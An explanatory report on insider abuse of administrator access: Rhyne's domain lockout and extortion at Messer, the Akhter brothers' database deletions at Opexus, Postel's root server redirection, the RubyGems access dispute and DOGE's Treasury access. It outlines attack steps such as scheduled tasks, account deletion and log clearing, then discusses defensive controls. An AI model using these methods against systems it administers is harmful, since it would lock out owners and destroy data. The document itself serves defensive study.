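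Companies with thousands of computers usually group them into a domain and keep user accounts in one place, so that a new employee doesn't need a separate account on every machine. When someone types a password at their desk, their computer sends the login to a domain controller, a server that checks it and approves or refuses it.

Whoever controls a domain administrator account can change the accounts and policies that the domain controller enforces. They can give any employee a new password and log in as that person, or delete the employee's account, without knowing the old password or having physical access to the employee's computer.

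An owner who loses control of the domain has one other way to log in, through the local administrator accounts stored on each computer. These accounts work even if the domain controller rejects everyone. To lock the owner out completely, an attacker must change their passwords too, as Rhyne planned to do.

### Seventeen days of preparation

Rhyne was a core infrastructure engineer and Messer's expert on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as software on a real one. The complaint does not establish whether he had his own domain administrator account, but he did not need one. On the morning of 9 November, someone using his laptop opened a company spreadsheet of passwords, including one for a legitimate domain administrator account. One person was therefore enough to take over Messer's domain, and anyone able to open that spreadsheet could have done it.

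The FBI dated the first malicious activity to about 8 November. On 9 November, Rhyne created an unauthorised virtual machine on the company's network. From the next day, he repeatedly logged in to the administrator account through it, which put an extra machine between his laptop and the domain controller. On 15 November, he placed standard administration tools on the domain controller. A week later, he searched the web for how to delete accounts, shut down computers remotely and clear Windows logs. The French technology site Clubic pointed out that he needed neither a software flaw nor ransomware. Security software that looks for malicious programs would have had little to find.

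On 25 November, the Saturday after Thanksgiving, Rhyne connected from home shortly after 7 a.m. At 7:48 he opened a session on the domain controller, the company's most sensitive kind of server. From 8:12 he created about 16 scheduled tasks, which are instructions that a computer carries out at a set time even if their author has logged out. He disconnected at about 9:45. The first tasks were due to run at 4 p.m., so they were on the server for at least six hours beforehand. If Messer's administrators had received an alert about the tasks, they could have cancelled them before losing their accounts.

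### What was planned and what took effect

At about 4 p.m., Messer's network administrators began receiving notices of password resets. They soon found that somebody had deleted every domain administrator account except one, and that one had a new password. The complaint gives exact figures for what Rhyne scheduled but much less detail about the results.

| Scheduled action | Planned scope | Known result |
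|---|---|---|
| Delete domain administrator accounts | 13 accounts | Administrators found the accounts deleted |
| Change the password of the remaining domain administrator account | 1 account | Administrators received a reset notice |
| Change users' passwords | 301 accounts | Administrators received reset notices for hundreds of accounts |
| Change local administrator passwords | 254 servers and 3,284 workstations | Not established |
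| Shut down servers | Dozens, over several days from 3 December | Not established |

Topping warns that the large numbers describe the plan, not the damage, but Clubic reported that Rhyne had locked thousands of machines and that some of the planned shutdowns went ahead. The complaint supports neither of Clubic's claims. Written about eight months after the date set for the first shutdown, it describes what the tasks would have done "if executed". In the Justice Department's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty* (2026), prosecutors wrote that Rhyne had threatened to "continue shutting down" servers, which might mean that some had already gone down, or may just be loose wording.

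At 4:44 p.m., some employees received an email with the subject line "Your Network Has Been Penetrated". Rhyne demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000, by 2 December. Otherwise, he wrote, 40 random servers would shut down each day for ten days, or up to 400 in total. He had scheduled shutdowns for only dozens. He also claimed to have deleted the company's backups, which the complaint does not confirm. The administrators already knew that his claim to have locked them out was true, which probably made the rest of the email more frightening.

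Rhyne had made himself the only person who could administer the domain. Deleting other administrators' accounts is much easier to notice than keeping a new password to oneself, as Childs did in San Francisco. But it locks out the people best able to undo the rest of the attack, so an attacker has good reason to do it early. A company rarely needs to delete 13 administrator accounts in one afternoon, so it could delay such a request for an hour while somebody checks it, without much disruption to ordinary work.

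The public record does not show how Messer regained control or how long that took, according to Topping. It also does not show whether the attack interrupted gas production or deliveries, which matters because Messer's customers include healthcare providers.

### How investigators connected the attack to Rhyne

The domain controller's records showed that the unauthorised virtual machine was the only system that had opened remote sessions on the administrator account that month. Messer's staff then found that Rhyne's account and laptop had connected to the virtual machine. This was strong evidence that his account was involved, but not yet that he was, because someone else could have stolen his password and framed him.

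Door records and security cameras helped rule that out. On 14 November, for example, Rhyne entered the headquarters at 7:05 a.m., and his account logged in to his laptop at 7:07 and connected to the virtual machine at 7:55. The same sequence appeared on other days. When he wasn't in the building, the connections came from his home internet address. Browsing on his laptop also stopped whenever browsing on the virtual machine began, as it would if one person were using both.

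Rhyne's biggest mistake in hiding his identity was using the same password for the virtual machine, the accounts he took over and the email address used to send the ransom demand. He had looked up how to clear Windows logs, though the complaint does not allege that he cleared any. Clearing them would not have erased the door records or camera footage, which would have been hard for him to alter unless they also depended on accounts in the domain.

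Rhyne was arrested in Missouri on 27 August 2024. The Justice Department's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Arrested for Attempted Data Extortion* (2024) listed three charges against him, which were extortion by threatening to damage a protected computer, intentional damage to a protected computer, and wire fraud. On 1 April 2026, he pleaded guilty to the first two, which carry a combined maximum of 15 years. Judge Michael Shipp sentenced him to 32 months in prison on 28 September 2026, and prosecutors announced the sentence a week later.

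### How Opexus came to hire the Akhters

Opexus, based in Washington, supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reported that both brothers had access to eCASE, which agencies used for audits, and FOIAXpress, which tracked requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

The brothers had already gone to prison for computer crimes. In 2015, both pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to gain unauthorised access to computers, including a government computer. Muneeb was sentenced to 39 months and Sohaib to 24, according to CyberScoop. Information Age reports that Sohaib had used a contractor's job to search State Department systems for personal details of his coworkers, a former employer and the federal agent investigating him. A past conviction need not rule someone out of all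 technical work, but these convictions were for abusing the kind of access Opexus was about to give them.

Opexus checked the brothers' backgrounds before hiring them. According to Sims, in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*, the company later admitted that the checks had not gone far enough. It is unclear what the checks covered or why they missed the convictions. The Justice Department had publicly announced the sentences in *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*, which named both men, so a web search would probably have revealed the convictions.

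The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an Opexus client that insures bank deposits, ran its own check on Sohaib. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this check revealed the brothers' criminal history, which Opexus had missed. By then, they had worked at Opexus for about a year.

They had also begun to misuse their access before they were dismissed. On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had submitted a complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of workplace discrimination. According to *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the Justice Department's press release on Sohaib's trial, Sohaib ran a database query and gave him the password. Someone then used it to enter the complainant's email account. The query could return the password only because the system stored it in readable form. Well-designed systems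 store a scrambled version that even an administrator cannot easily turn back into the password.

Information Age attributes the dismissals to this incident, but prosecutors wrote that Opexus dismissed both men after discovering Sohaib's conviction. The prosecutors' version is more likely to be right because it draws on trial evidence and agrees with the report of the background check.

### The dismissal call

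On 18 February 2025, Opexus called the brothers to a video meeting with human resources and dismissed them. It disabled Sohaib's network access and Windows account during the meeting but missed Muneeb's. Sims reports that within six minutes Muneeb had locked other users out of a database and begun deleting it.

The cybersecurity company Mandiant investigated the attack for Opexus, and Bloomberg obtained its report. *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025) includes Bloomberg's summary. According to that summary, Muneeb was still in the meeting when he used his company laptop to open an Internal Revenue Service database and block others from connecting to it. He deleted a General Services Administration database, then 33 more, including one that held FOIA requests to many agencies. Prosecutors said the attack came immediately after the dismissal. The two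 versions are compatible if Opexus dismissed the brothers early in the call and then kept talking.

He eventually deleted about 96 databases. Information Age reports that he ran commands for 56 minutes, and Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026) also puts the deletions within an hour. Prosecutors wrote "several hours" in their press release on the verdict, which might include the theft of files that Sims also places within hours of the dismissal. Muneeb took 1,805 EEOC files and tax information on more than 450 people.

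Blocking other users before deleting a database is a small lockout that aids sabotage by stopping colleagues from saving data or interfering. Rhyne deleted the other administrators' accounts for a similar purpose, but he wanted Messer to keep its systems long enough to pay a ransom for them. Prosecutors have described no ransom demand by Muneeb Akhter, and without one he had no reason to leave anything intact.

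The press release on the verdict attributes the deletions to both brothers. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* (2025), the later of two indictments, charges both men with conspiracy but only Muneeb with intentionally damaging a computer, which fits the evidence that only his account still worked.

The attackers improvised their attempts to hide their attacks. Rhyne looked up how to clear logs three days beforehand. According to The Record, Muneeb asked an AI tool a similar question one minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database. The Justice Department also alleged that the brothers had their company laptops wiped before returning them. None of this helped much, because the attackers overlooked Messer's door records and a Microsoft Teams recording that the brothers had left running after their dismissal call. Ars Technica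 reported that the recording captured the brothers during the attack.

### Verdict and losses

A federal jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and possessing firearms as a convicted felon. He faced up to 21 years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for 9 September. Muneeb signed a plea agreement before the trial but sent handwritten letters from prison asking to withdraw it. Sims reports that Muneeb called his lawyer ineffective and wanted to represent himself. By early October 2026, no sentence for either brother appeared to be public, and it was unclear whether Muneeb's plea would stand.

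It is also unclear how many of the 96 databases Opexus recovered. The Record repeats Bloomberg's finding that certain agencies permanently lost all FOIA requests from 14 to 18 February 2025. Such a short gap suggests that Opexus had backups for those agencies, the last usable one from about 14 February. Another agency lost its records of requests from 18 February to 18 March. That gap starts on the day of the attack, so an old backup cannot explain it. The agency's system may have been unable to record new requests for a month, or something may have gone wrong during the recovery.

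These losses affected people with no connection to Opexus. Someone who filed a request on 15 February might have waited weeks for an answer before learning that the agency no longer had a record of it.

### A second approval for bulk changes

If Messer had required a second administrator to approve any change to more than, say, five accounts, Rhyne's tasks would have stalled at 4 p.m., and the approval request would have exposed him. The rule would have had to cover the changes themselves as well as logins, since the tasks ran hours after he had disconnected. He could still have bypassed the rule alone if the administrator account he was using could switch it off, or if the spreadsheet held a second administrator's password.

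He might also have deleted the accounts one at a time to stay under the limit. A sensible rule would therefore count changes over a whole day and treat the removal of any administrator as serious. The company would also need a second approver on call, since it might have to reset hundreds of passwords immediately if it discovered a real intruder.

The same rule would not have protected Opexus, because Muneeb deleted databases, not accounts. Requiring a second person to approve database deletions would probably have stopped him on 18 February, when Sohaib could no longer log in. It might have failed a few weeks earlier if both brothers had been approvers, because Sohaib had been willing to look up a stranger's password at Muneeb's request. A two-person rule requires the two people to be independent, so an employer should not let close relatives approve each other's work.

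### Removing access at dismissal

Closing Muneeb's account before the call would have prevented almost all the damage at Opexus. The company evidently knew to do this, because it closed Sohaib's. When an employer dismisses two people together, it needs to close both people's accounts before telling either of them. Video calls make this awkward, since a remote employee may need a company laptop to join, but an employer can leave the meeting software working and block all other access.

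Other recent cases show what other access employers need to close off when workers leave. Topping describes Ezekiel Potter, a former IT employee of an Iowa school district, who used credentials he still had to delete accounts and revoke staff access. Classes stopped for several hours in January 2025, and he was sentenced to 21 months in prison. The Justice Department's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer’s network* describes how Maxwell Schultz retaliated for his dismissal by getting in through another employee's account, so disabling his own could not have kept him out. He caused more than $860,000 in losses and was sentenced to 24 months. CERT's 2005 study had found that most saboteurs no longer had authorised access when they attacked.

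Removing access promptly would not have stopped Rhyne, who was still an employee and had given Messer no obvious reason to dismiss him. Even if the company had dismissed him at noon on 25 November and disabled his personal account, his tasks would still have run at 4 p.m., and he would still have known the shared administrator account's password. To remove him completely, Messer would have had to change every password in the spreadsheet, find the virtual machine and check the domain controller for tasks. An employer can change passwords from a list, but it has to search for machines and tasks that a departing engineer has hidden.

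Code planted in advance creates the same difficulty, because closing an account stops its owner from giving new instructions but doesn't remove code already in place. The Justice Department reported a four-year sentence for a man who had put a "kill switch" on his employer's network while he still worked there.

### Backups beyond an administrator's reach

A backup limits the damage from deletion to what changed since the last copy. In the Opexus attack, some agencies apparently lost four days of requests, and hourly copies would have reduced that loss. No backup could have undone the theft of the EEOC files and tax records, because Muneeb already had them.

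The copies are useful only if the person deleting the originals cannot delete them too. Even copies kept in another building are at risk if the backup server accepts logins from the same domain, because an attacker who controls the domain controller can give himself a backup operator's password and erase them remotely. The backup system needs its own accounts, held by somebody other than the domain's administrators. Some storage systems also prevent anyone from deleting a copy before a set date. The saboteur in the 2005 CERT study who bullied a coworker into handing over the only tapes could not have used that tactic to delete copies on such a system.

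If Messer had such backups, it could have known that Rhyne's claim to have deleted them was false, and it would have had less reason to pay. The backups would not have prevented the lockout, and the company would still have had to rebuild its domain from an earlier copy. Rhyne's long preparation made it harder to choose which copy to use. One from 24 November would have restored the 13 administrators' access, but also the tools he had placed on the domain controller and the old password for the shared administrator account, which he had found in the spreadsheet. Messer would have had to change that password before reconnecting the server, or Rhyne could have repeated the attack.

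## Disputes over who may administer: the internet's root servers, 1998, and RubyGems, 2025

Messer and Opexus clearly owned the systems their engineers attacked. Ownership was less clear in January 1998, when Jon Postel persuaded most operators of the internet's root name servers to take their master file from his machine instead of a government contractor's. Postel ran the office that assigned the internet's names and numbers. Ownership was also unclear in September 2025, when the nonprofit Ruby Central removed long-standing maintainers of RubyGems, the package system for the programming language Ruby. One of the removed maintainers then used the root account of the cloud service that hosted RubyGems. Each side in these disputes believed it had the right to administer the system.

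### What the root file does

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical address, and the Domain Name System translates names into these numbers in stages. A computer looking for www.example.com may start by querying a root name server. As Gordon Irlam explained, a root server may not have the address, but it can always identify the name server to query next. Here it refers the computer to the servers for .com, which refer it to the server for example.com, which supplies the address.

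The root servers answer queries from the root file, or root zone, a short list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr and the servers responsible for each. Whoever edits the list can create a new top-level domain or assign an existing one to someone else's servers. In 1998, 13 root servers published the list. Network Solutions, a company working under a US government agreement, kept the master copy on the first server, and the other 12 copied it.

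Postel had helped design the system. The National Academies trace its origins partly to a 1982 paper on domain names that he wrote with Zaw-Sing Su. By 1998 he ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which consisted of Postel and a few colleagues at a University of Southern California institute, with government funding. By custom, IANA decided what belonged in the root file and Network Solutions published it.

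### One request to eight operators

According to Domain Mondo's *The Day Jon Postel Freed Internet Root* (2015), Postel emailed eight of the 12 operators on 28 January 1998. The email's text, forwarded in the mailing-list thread *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, reads as a request, though the site describes it as an instruction. Postel wrote that "we would like to have" the operators' servers copy the root file directly from IANA's machine. He promised that the data would be identical to Network Solutions' and that the procedures for changing the file would stay the same.

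All eight operators complied. The other four servers, which belonged to Network Solutions, NASA and the US military, kept copying from Network Solutions. Postel appears to have asked only the operators likely to agree.

He could not have changed most of the eight servers himself, because they belonged to other organisations, some outside the United States. An argument in May 1997 on a network operators' mailing list, under the subject *eDNS*, helps explain why the operators agreed. One participant, apparently a root server operator, insisted that he took his root file from IANA. Another produced a trace showing that the machine he copied from belonged to Network Solutions. The operator replied that IANA had asked Network Solutions to publish the file, and that he would use a different source if IANA told him to, even one he had just dismissed.

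An operator who thought this way would have seen Postel as only changing who distributed a file that already belonged to IANA. Moving eight servers formally required several independent organisations to agree, but in practice one trusted person could get it done by asking.

This is limited evidence about the operators' judgement, because they could check the request by comparing the two files and reverse it by changing a setting back. They might well have refused a file that deleted .com. But none of the eight seems to have insisted on hearing from Network Solutions or the government first. The same deference can weaken a two-person rule, since a second approval adds little protection if the approver always trusts the person asking.

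As long as the two files were identical, the change should have made no difference to people using the internet. But Postel no longer needed Network Solutions' help to edit the copy that eight servers used. If he had added a new top-level domain, websites under it would have worked or failed depending on which root server a computer queried. This was a realistic worry because by 1998 Postel supported a plan to add seven such domains, with companies competing to register names in them. In 1994 he had called new top-level domains extremely unlikely, in a passage that Domain Mondo quotes.

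### A test or an attempted hijacking

Postel said he had been running a test. According to Tech Monitor, he said it had shown that the root servers could switch smoothly to a new source, as they would probably have to when the planned reforms of the domain name system took effect. He said the test began on 23 January, five days before the date Domain Mondo gives for the email, and the discrepancy is unexplained. Tech Monitor also reported that he had told neither Network Solutions nor the government, and that some people saw the change as an attempt to hijack the internet.

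*History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) collects reactions quoted by the Associated Press. Becky Burr of the US Commerce Department said she was very concerned that Postel had acted "without consultation with the United States government". Chris Clough, a spokesman for Network Solutions, said the worry was "who can authorize changes" to the internet's infrastructure. By later accounts, Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, told Postel to reverse the change, and he did.

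Postel's email supports his explanation, because he described the change as a small step in a transition and left the data alone. But an engineer testing live servers would normally warn the company whose machine they were about to stop using. The successful test also showed that the operators of most of the root servers would follow Postel if he broke with Network Solutions. He may have intended both to test the transition and to demonstrate that support.

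The government had already begun reforming the system before the redirection. On 30 January, the Commerce Department published a proposal to hand the management of names and numbers to a private nonprofit, which it must have been working on for some time. But the redirection made it harder to rely on custom to settle who had authority. In its final policy statement that June, the department warned that the internet needed a consistent and authoritative set of root servers. ICANN, the nonprofit that took over IANA's work, was founded in September. In October, the government amended its agreement with Network Solutions to require the company to get written direction from an official before changing the root file. The US government kept a formal role in approving changes until 2016.

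Postel died that October. According to the Internet Hall of Fame, he had been due to become ICANN's chief technology officer, so the episode evidently had not destroyed his standing. *History of the Root Server System* (2020), by RSSAC, the committee that represents root server operators at ICANN, gives the change a neutral heading, "DNS Root Provision Modification".

### Who had authority over RubyGems

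Ruby programmers share code in packages called gems. The website RubyGems.org hosts the gems, and developers use two programs, RubyGems and Bundler, to download them and select compatible versions. The website has servers, running costs and personal data, so somebody must take legal responsibility for it. The two programs are open-source software that anybody may copy and modify.

Ruby Central had a good claim to the website but a much weaker one to the programs. The nonprofit began in 2001 as a conference organiser, and Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, reports that it helped pay for the website's hosting from the start. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, a group founded by the RubyGems maintainer André Arko, and became the only funder of paid work on running the website. But Brockmeier found nothing in the merger agreement that gave Ruby Central control of the two programs,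 and no sign that the maintainers had ever agreed to hand them over.

The maintainers based their claim on years of work, much of it unpaid, and on the projects' written policies. Arko (2026) argues that Ruby Central had paid for only a few percent of the work that created and sustained the projects over 22 years. In a recorded call, four of the developers told Ruby Central that existing administrators should choose new ones from people who had earned the position by contributing code. Under this rule, Ruby Central would have remained responsible for the website but unable to appoint the people who controlled access to it.

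The two claims conflicted because the code for the website and the programs was kept in the same place on GitHub. Members of certain GitHub teams could also install new code on the website or use its administration panel, where they could change who owned a gem. Ruby Central therefore could not fully remove someone from the website without changing their GitHub access, but Marty Haught, its director of open source, was not a GitHub administrator. The most detailed account of what followed is *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) by Richard Schneeman, writing as schneems, who joined Ruby Central's open-source committee after the events and reconstructed them from interviews, messages and GitHub's audit log. According to his report, in February 2025 Arko had removed the last person who held administrator rights on Ruby Central's behalf.

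### Two removals in nine days

Arko resigned as a paid adviser to Ruby Central in June 2025 over its choice of conference speaker. He said he would continue working on the open-source projects, and he kept a paid shift as the website's backup on-call engineer. In August, Ruby Central was short of money and wanted to cut that shift, which cost about $50,000 a year. Arko offered to do it for free if his consultancy could analyse the website's access logs and sell information about which companies used which gems. Later that month, he announced rv, a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. He was developing it with Samuel Giddins, a Ruby Central security engineer who was about to leave. The next day, Haught told the committee he had already been planning to speed up Arko's removal.

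On 9 September, Haught asked the maintainer Hiroshi Shibata to change the GitHub permissions. Early the next morning, Shibata took top-level administrator rights from Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde, and gave them to Haught. In the first public report, which Brockmeier summarises, the maintainer Ellen Dash wrote that everyone except Haught had been removed. The audit log supports a narrower claim, that the three kept administrator rights over the projects' code but lost control of the account above it.

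Arko said he would find someone to restore his rights whether or not Ruby Central approved. Shibata restored all three men's access on 16 September at Ruby Central's request. Emde told Brockmeier that Ruby Central asked the three men not to seek revenge, although any one of them could have removed Haught and Shibata. The truce gave both sides a reason to act first, because whichever side did could remove the other before it responded.

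Ruby Central's board met on 18 September and decided to remove Arko and Giddins. Haught carried out the decision at 17:56 UTC. He also meant to reduce Emde's access, in case Emde let the others back in. GitHub instead removed all three from every project, along with David Rodríguez, Bundler's most prolific contributor, whom Ruby Central had wanted to keep. Haught could not undo this alone, because anyone removed had to accept a new invitation. He apologised by email, and Rodríguez declined to return.

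Some of the clean-up that evening was overdue. Of the 15 developers who lost team access, 14 had not contributed since 2022 or earlier, and two of those had never contributed any code. The exception was Dash, who called the removals a hostile takeover in an account she published the next day.

Haught told the maintainers that the board had forced him to act because of legal risk. Publicly, Ruby Central said it had acted to protect the software supply chain. Critics suspected pressure from a sponsor, Shopify. The Ruby developer Joel Drapper reported on his blog that, according to an anonymous source, a funding offer depended on removing certain maintainers. A board member, Freedom Dumlao, wrote that Ruby Central had faced a deadline to introduce controls or lose funding. In a *Source of Truth Update* of 24 October 2025, Ruby Central denied that sponsors had been involved in any decisions or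 deadlines, which is hard to reconcile with Dumlao's statement. Haught's August message shows that the wish to remove Arko predated the September conference where, according to Drapper's source, the offer was made, but money may still have affected the timing.

### The root password nobody changed

Ruby Central emailed Arko at 18:04 UTC on 18 September to say it had removed his access to the live website. It had withdrawn his personal credentials for AWS, which hosted the website, and his access to the vault where staff kept the root password. But it had not changed the root password, so anyone with a copy could still use it.

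The two main accounts of the next 12 days are Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025) and Arko's *The RubyGems “security incident”* (2025), which he published the same day.

| Time (UTC) | Ruby Central's account | Arko's account |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September, 18:04 | It tells Arko that his access and on-call work have ended | He still regards himself as the main engineer on call |
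| 19 September, 04:34 to 04:39 | Someone in San Francisco logs in as root, changes the password, reduces other users' access and lists the account's permissions | He locks down the account in case attackers are behind the removals |
| 28 September, 05:49 | Someone in Tokyo logs in as root and checks when other users were last active | His reply does not discuss this login |
| 30 September, 15:25 | Someone in Los Angeles logs in as root and obtains credentials that later appear in a published screenshot | Someone asks whether he still has access, and he finds that he does |
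| 30 September, 17:23 | Arko reports his access by email; Drapper publishes the screenshot seven minutes later | He reports the problem immediately |
| 30 September, 18:24 | It resets the password and regains control | Other shared credentials still work on 5 October |

Arko argues that he was protecting a service he was paid to defend. The maintainers had lost their permissions, regained them and lost them again, and Haught had just written that he had "messed up". Arko says he feared that someone had hacked an account or tricked a staff member. He left the root account's recovery email under Ruby Central's control, which is consistent with a temporary precaution. Ruby Central regained the account within four minutes of discovering that its password no longer worked.

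Arko's explanation has weaknesses. More than ten hours before the root login, Ruby Central had told him that it was pausing on-call work and asked for a final invoice. In the apology that Arko quotes as evidence of confusion, Haught also wrote that the board had ordered the removals, which should have made a hacked account seem less likely. Most importantly, an engineer who locks an account to protect a client would normally tell the client. Arko says he realised within a couple of days that the removals were deliberate, but he did not report his access until 30 September, and his email did not mention that he had changed the password.

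The Tokyo login also casts doubt on his claim that he discovered the access on 30 September. Ruby Central attributes the login to the same person partly because a Ruby conference had just taken place in Tokyo. The stronger evidence is that whoever logged in needed the new password.

Ruby Central's own conduct was poor. It had announced that it was tightening security, but nobody noticed for 11 days that its most powerful password no longer worked, which a routine login would have revealed. It reported that it had revoked all the old credentials on 30 September, yet five days later Arko told it that several still worked. He also says that it removed him from the wrong password manager, because the engineers who ran the website used a separate one. Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* of 10 October 2025 called the episode a "procedural lapse in credential management". Arko says that Ruby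 Central's lawyer had by then accused him of a federal crime.

### Evidence of misuse

Nobody has shown that Arko copied users' data or tampered with a gem. In October 2025, Ruby Central reported that the website had kept running, that nobody had accessed users' personal information and that it had no evidence that data had been copied. It suspected him largely because of his August proposal. Arko replied that he wanted only information about companies, not individuals. That may be true, but his consultancy would have had to process logs containing people's internet addresses to produce that information. He also made the proposal openly, which is very different from taking the logs. Schneeman reports that Arko renewed the idea on 17 September, offering to leave quietly in exchange for a licence to use and resell the logs.

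Ruby Central's statement about personal information now looks too confident. In March 2026, its board wrote on Ruby Central's website that an independent audit had been inconclusive because key logs were no longer available. The board did not explain which logs were missing or why. In *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central* (2026), Arko counted three audits that found no evidence of compromise and hoped they would settle the matter. The audits cannot clear him completely without the missing logs, but the absence of those logs is not evidence against him.

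### What has been settled since

On 17 October 2025, Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the language's core team would take over the two programs, RubyGems and Bundler, from Ruby Central, which kept the website. This separated the code from the service, as members of Ruby Central's committee had suggested before the removals. Emde and Rodríguez told Brockmeier that nobody had consulted them. The former maintainers started a rival service, gem.coop, which copies every gem on RubyGems.org and now lets developers publish their own.

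The legal dispute was still open in the summer of 2026. Arko had registered a trademark on the name Bundler, much as Terry Childs had tried to register San Francisco's network configurations as his property. Arko (2025) notes that a trademark does not affect the copyright, which remains with the contributors. In April 2026 he offered to drop his claims if Ruby Central withdrew its legal threats, paid his legal costs and stated publicly that he had not harmed the service. According to Arko's *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* (2026), Ruby Central still insisted in July that he abandon both the trademark claim and a claim for back pay. Ruby Central's board has said that it did not start any litigation, but this does not rule out that it threatened to.

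The dispute has harmed both sides. According to Arko, Ruby Central has lost nine of its ten open-source contributors and five of its seven board members. Ruby Central has accepted responsibility for failing to consult the maintainers and has introduced written procedures for removing people's access, which it lacked in September 2025.

### Takeover or duty

Postel, Haught and Arko each took control from other administrators. They explained this as responsible management, with Postel preparing for a transition, Haught securing a service and Arko defending it from possible attackers. Their critics called these acts a hijacking, a hostile takeover and a crime, respectively. Audit logs could not settle who was entitled to act. A two-person rule would not have settled it either, because each side had enough people to approve its own actions and the dispute was over whose approval counted.

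Each man's conduct can still be judged without deciding who was the rightful administrator. Postel told the operators exactly what would change, kept the data identical and could easily reverse the switch, but he did not tell the two organisations most likely to object. Haught had his board's approval, but he used a control he did not understand and expelled people he wanted to keep. Arko left Ruby Central a way back into its account, but let it believe for 11 days that its password still worked.

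## Administrator access granted by order: US agencies in 2025

In early 2025, a dispute arose over whether the people in charge of the US Treasury could order staff to give newcomers access to its payment systems. Nobody disputed that the Treasury owned those systems, whereas at RubyGems two sides claimed the right to run the same account. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit with teams inside each agency. The order required agency heads to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems. The agencies' own administrators would create the accounts, so nobody needed to break in.

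The evidence is much stronger for the Treasury than for the National Labor Relations Board. Treasury officials admitted most of the facts in court filings, and two sets of auditors checked them. The account of what happened at the Board in March 2025 rests largely on one employee's allegations, which the Board denies.

### What DOGE staff received at the Treasury

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service pays most of the federal government's bills. In the 2025 fiscal year it made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion. Agencies submit payments through the Secure Payment System, where one employee enters the details and another certifies them. A second system, the Payment Automation Manager, then processes domestic payments.

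In January 2025, the Treasury assigned two DOGE team members, Thomas Krause and Marko Elez, to two projects on these systems, one to study how payments worked and the other to flag foreign aid payments for review. In *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025), Gioeli, a deputy commissioner of the bureau, acknowledged that the plan gave one person broader access than the bureau had allowed before.

Career staff tried to limit the risk. Elez could connect only through a bureau laptop that logged his activity and blocked USB drives and cloud storage. He received copies of the source code in an isolated area, where he could edit them but not install them on the live systems. His access to live data was supposed to be read-only. Under this plan, he could see and copy a great deal of data but could not change it, alter anyone's access or edit the logs.

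The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, largely confirmed this. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) refers to Elez only as "employee B", but the dates and duties match his. GAO found that he could view, copy and print data in three systems and read source code for three. Gioeli had sworn that Elez's access to one of those systems, used for accounting, was never set up. The bureau removed his access on 6 February, the day he resigned.

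Some early press reports described broader access than these findings show. According to Zero Day's *Court Documents Shed New Light on DOGE Access and Activity*, Wired reported on 4 February that Elez could change code and had write access to two of the Treasury's most sensitive systems. GAO found that he had write access to the data in one system, for about a day.

### The mistaken write access

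The bureau admits that it mistakenly gave Elez's account the power to add, change and delete data in the Secure Payment System, but sources disagree about when. Gioeli swore that staff discovered the error on the morning of 6 February, and that Elez had been connected with write access during a supervised session the day before.

The Treasury inspector general's audit, *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), found that staff granted Elez write access on 31 January and corrected it on 1 February. GAO found the same dates in the account logs. Elez first logged in on 5 February, so by these dates he never had write access he could use. By Gioeli's account, Elez had write access for one session while database administrators watched. In both accounts, he changed nothing.

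The auditors are more likely to be right, because Gioeli was writing within days of the event and said the review of the logs was unfinished. It is still unclear how staff could have discovered the error on 6 February if somebody had fixed it five days earlier. If the bureau corrected the account on 1 February, the timing of Elez's resignation is weaker evidence for the suspicion raised in emptywheel's *Marko Elez “Resigned” the Day His Write Access to Payment Systems Was Discovered*. Deccan Herald's *Musk ally was accidentally given broad access to sensitive Treasury data* reports that he resigned after the discovery of racist social media posts.

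The error arose from the access request. GAO found that the request had switched several times between "read-only" and "read/write", and that the last entry before approval was "read/write". The administrator who set up the account had therefore followed the approved request. emptywheel's *The List of Rules Marko Elez Didn’t Sign* describes a similar reversal, on 30 and 31 January, in documents the Treasury gave the court. GAO recommended a process for checking that the access granted matches the access approved, but this account might have passed such a check because both were "read/write".

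According to GAO, someone using the account could have changed payment amounts while the error lasted. The Secure Payment System's two-person rule applies to the employees who enter and certify payments, so someone who can edit the underlying database may be able to change a payment without either of them.

### An unencrypted email and an unlogged observer

On 30 January, Elez emailed a spreadsheet to two DOGE staff at another agency, the General Services Administration. It listed payments by the foreign aid agency USAID to more than 350 people, with their names. He had password-protected the file but put the password in the same email, so GAO treated the file as unencrypted. The Treasury admitted in court in March 2025 that he had broken the bureau's rules. Its privacy officer considered the information low-risk because it contained no social security numbers or birth dates, Fortune (2025)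 reported.

The bureau's software did not block the email because staff had set it up mainly to find personal data leaving the government. Staff did not review such emails to other agencies either, and they found this one only when they examined his laptop after he had left. On 11 February, Gioeli had sworn that preliminary reviews showed no unauthorised use. The Treasury used the laptop's records to correct that statement about a month later.

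No such records exist for Krause. He had what officials called "over the shoulder" access: he could ask bureau staff to open any payment system and show him the data. He had no account, so the logs did not link anything to him. The bureau admitted to GAO that it could not fully list the systems he had seen, though a written note of each session would have been enough to do so. Critics raised this gap again in the *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026).

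GAO found that the bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 controls it examined, one of which turned out not to apply. Elez never signed the bureau's security rules or completed its security training. Security staff assumed he had signed because he had a bureau laptop, which employees normally receive only after signing.

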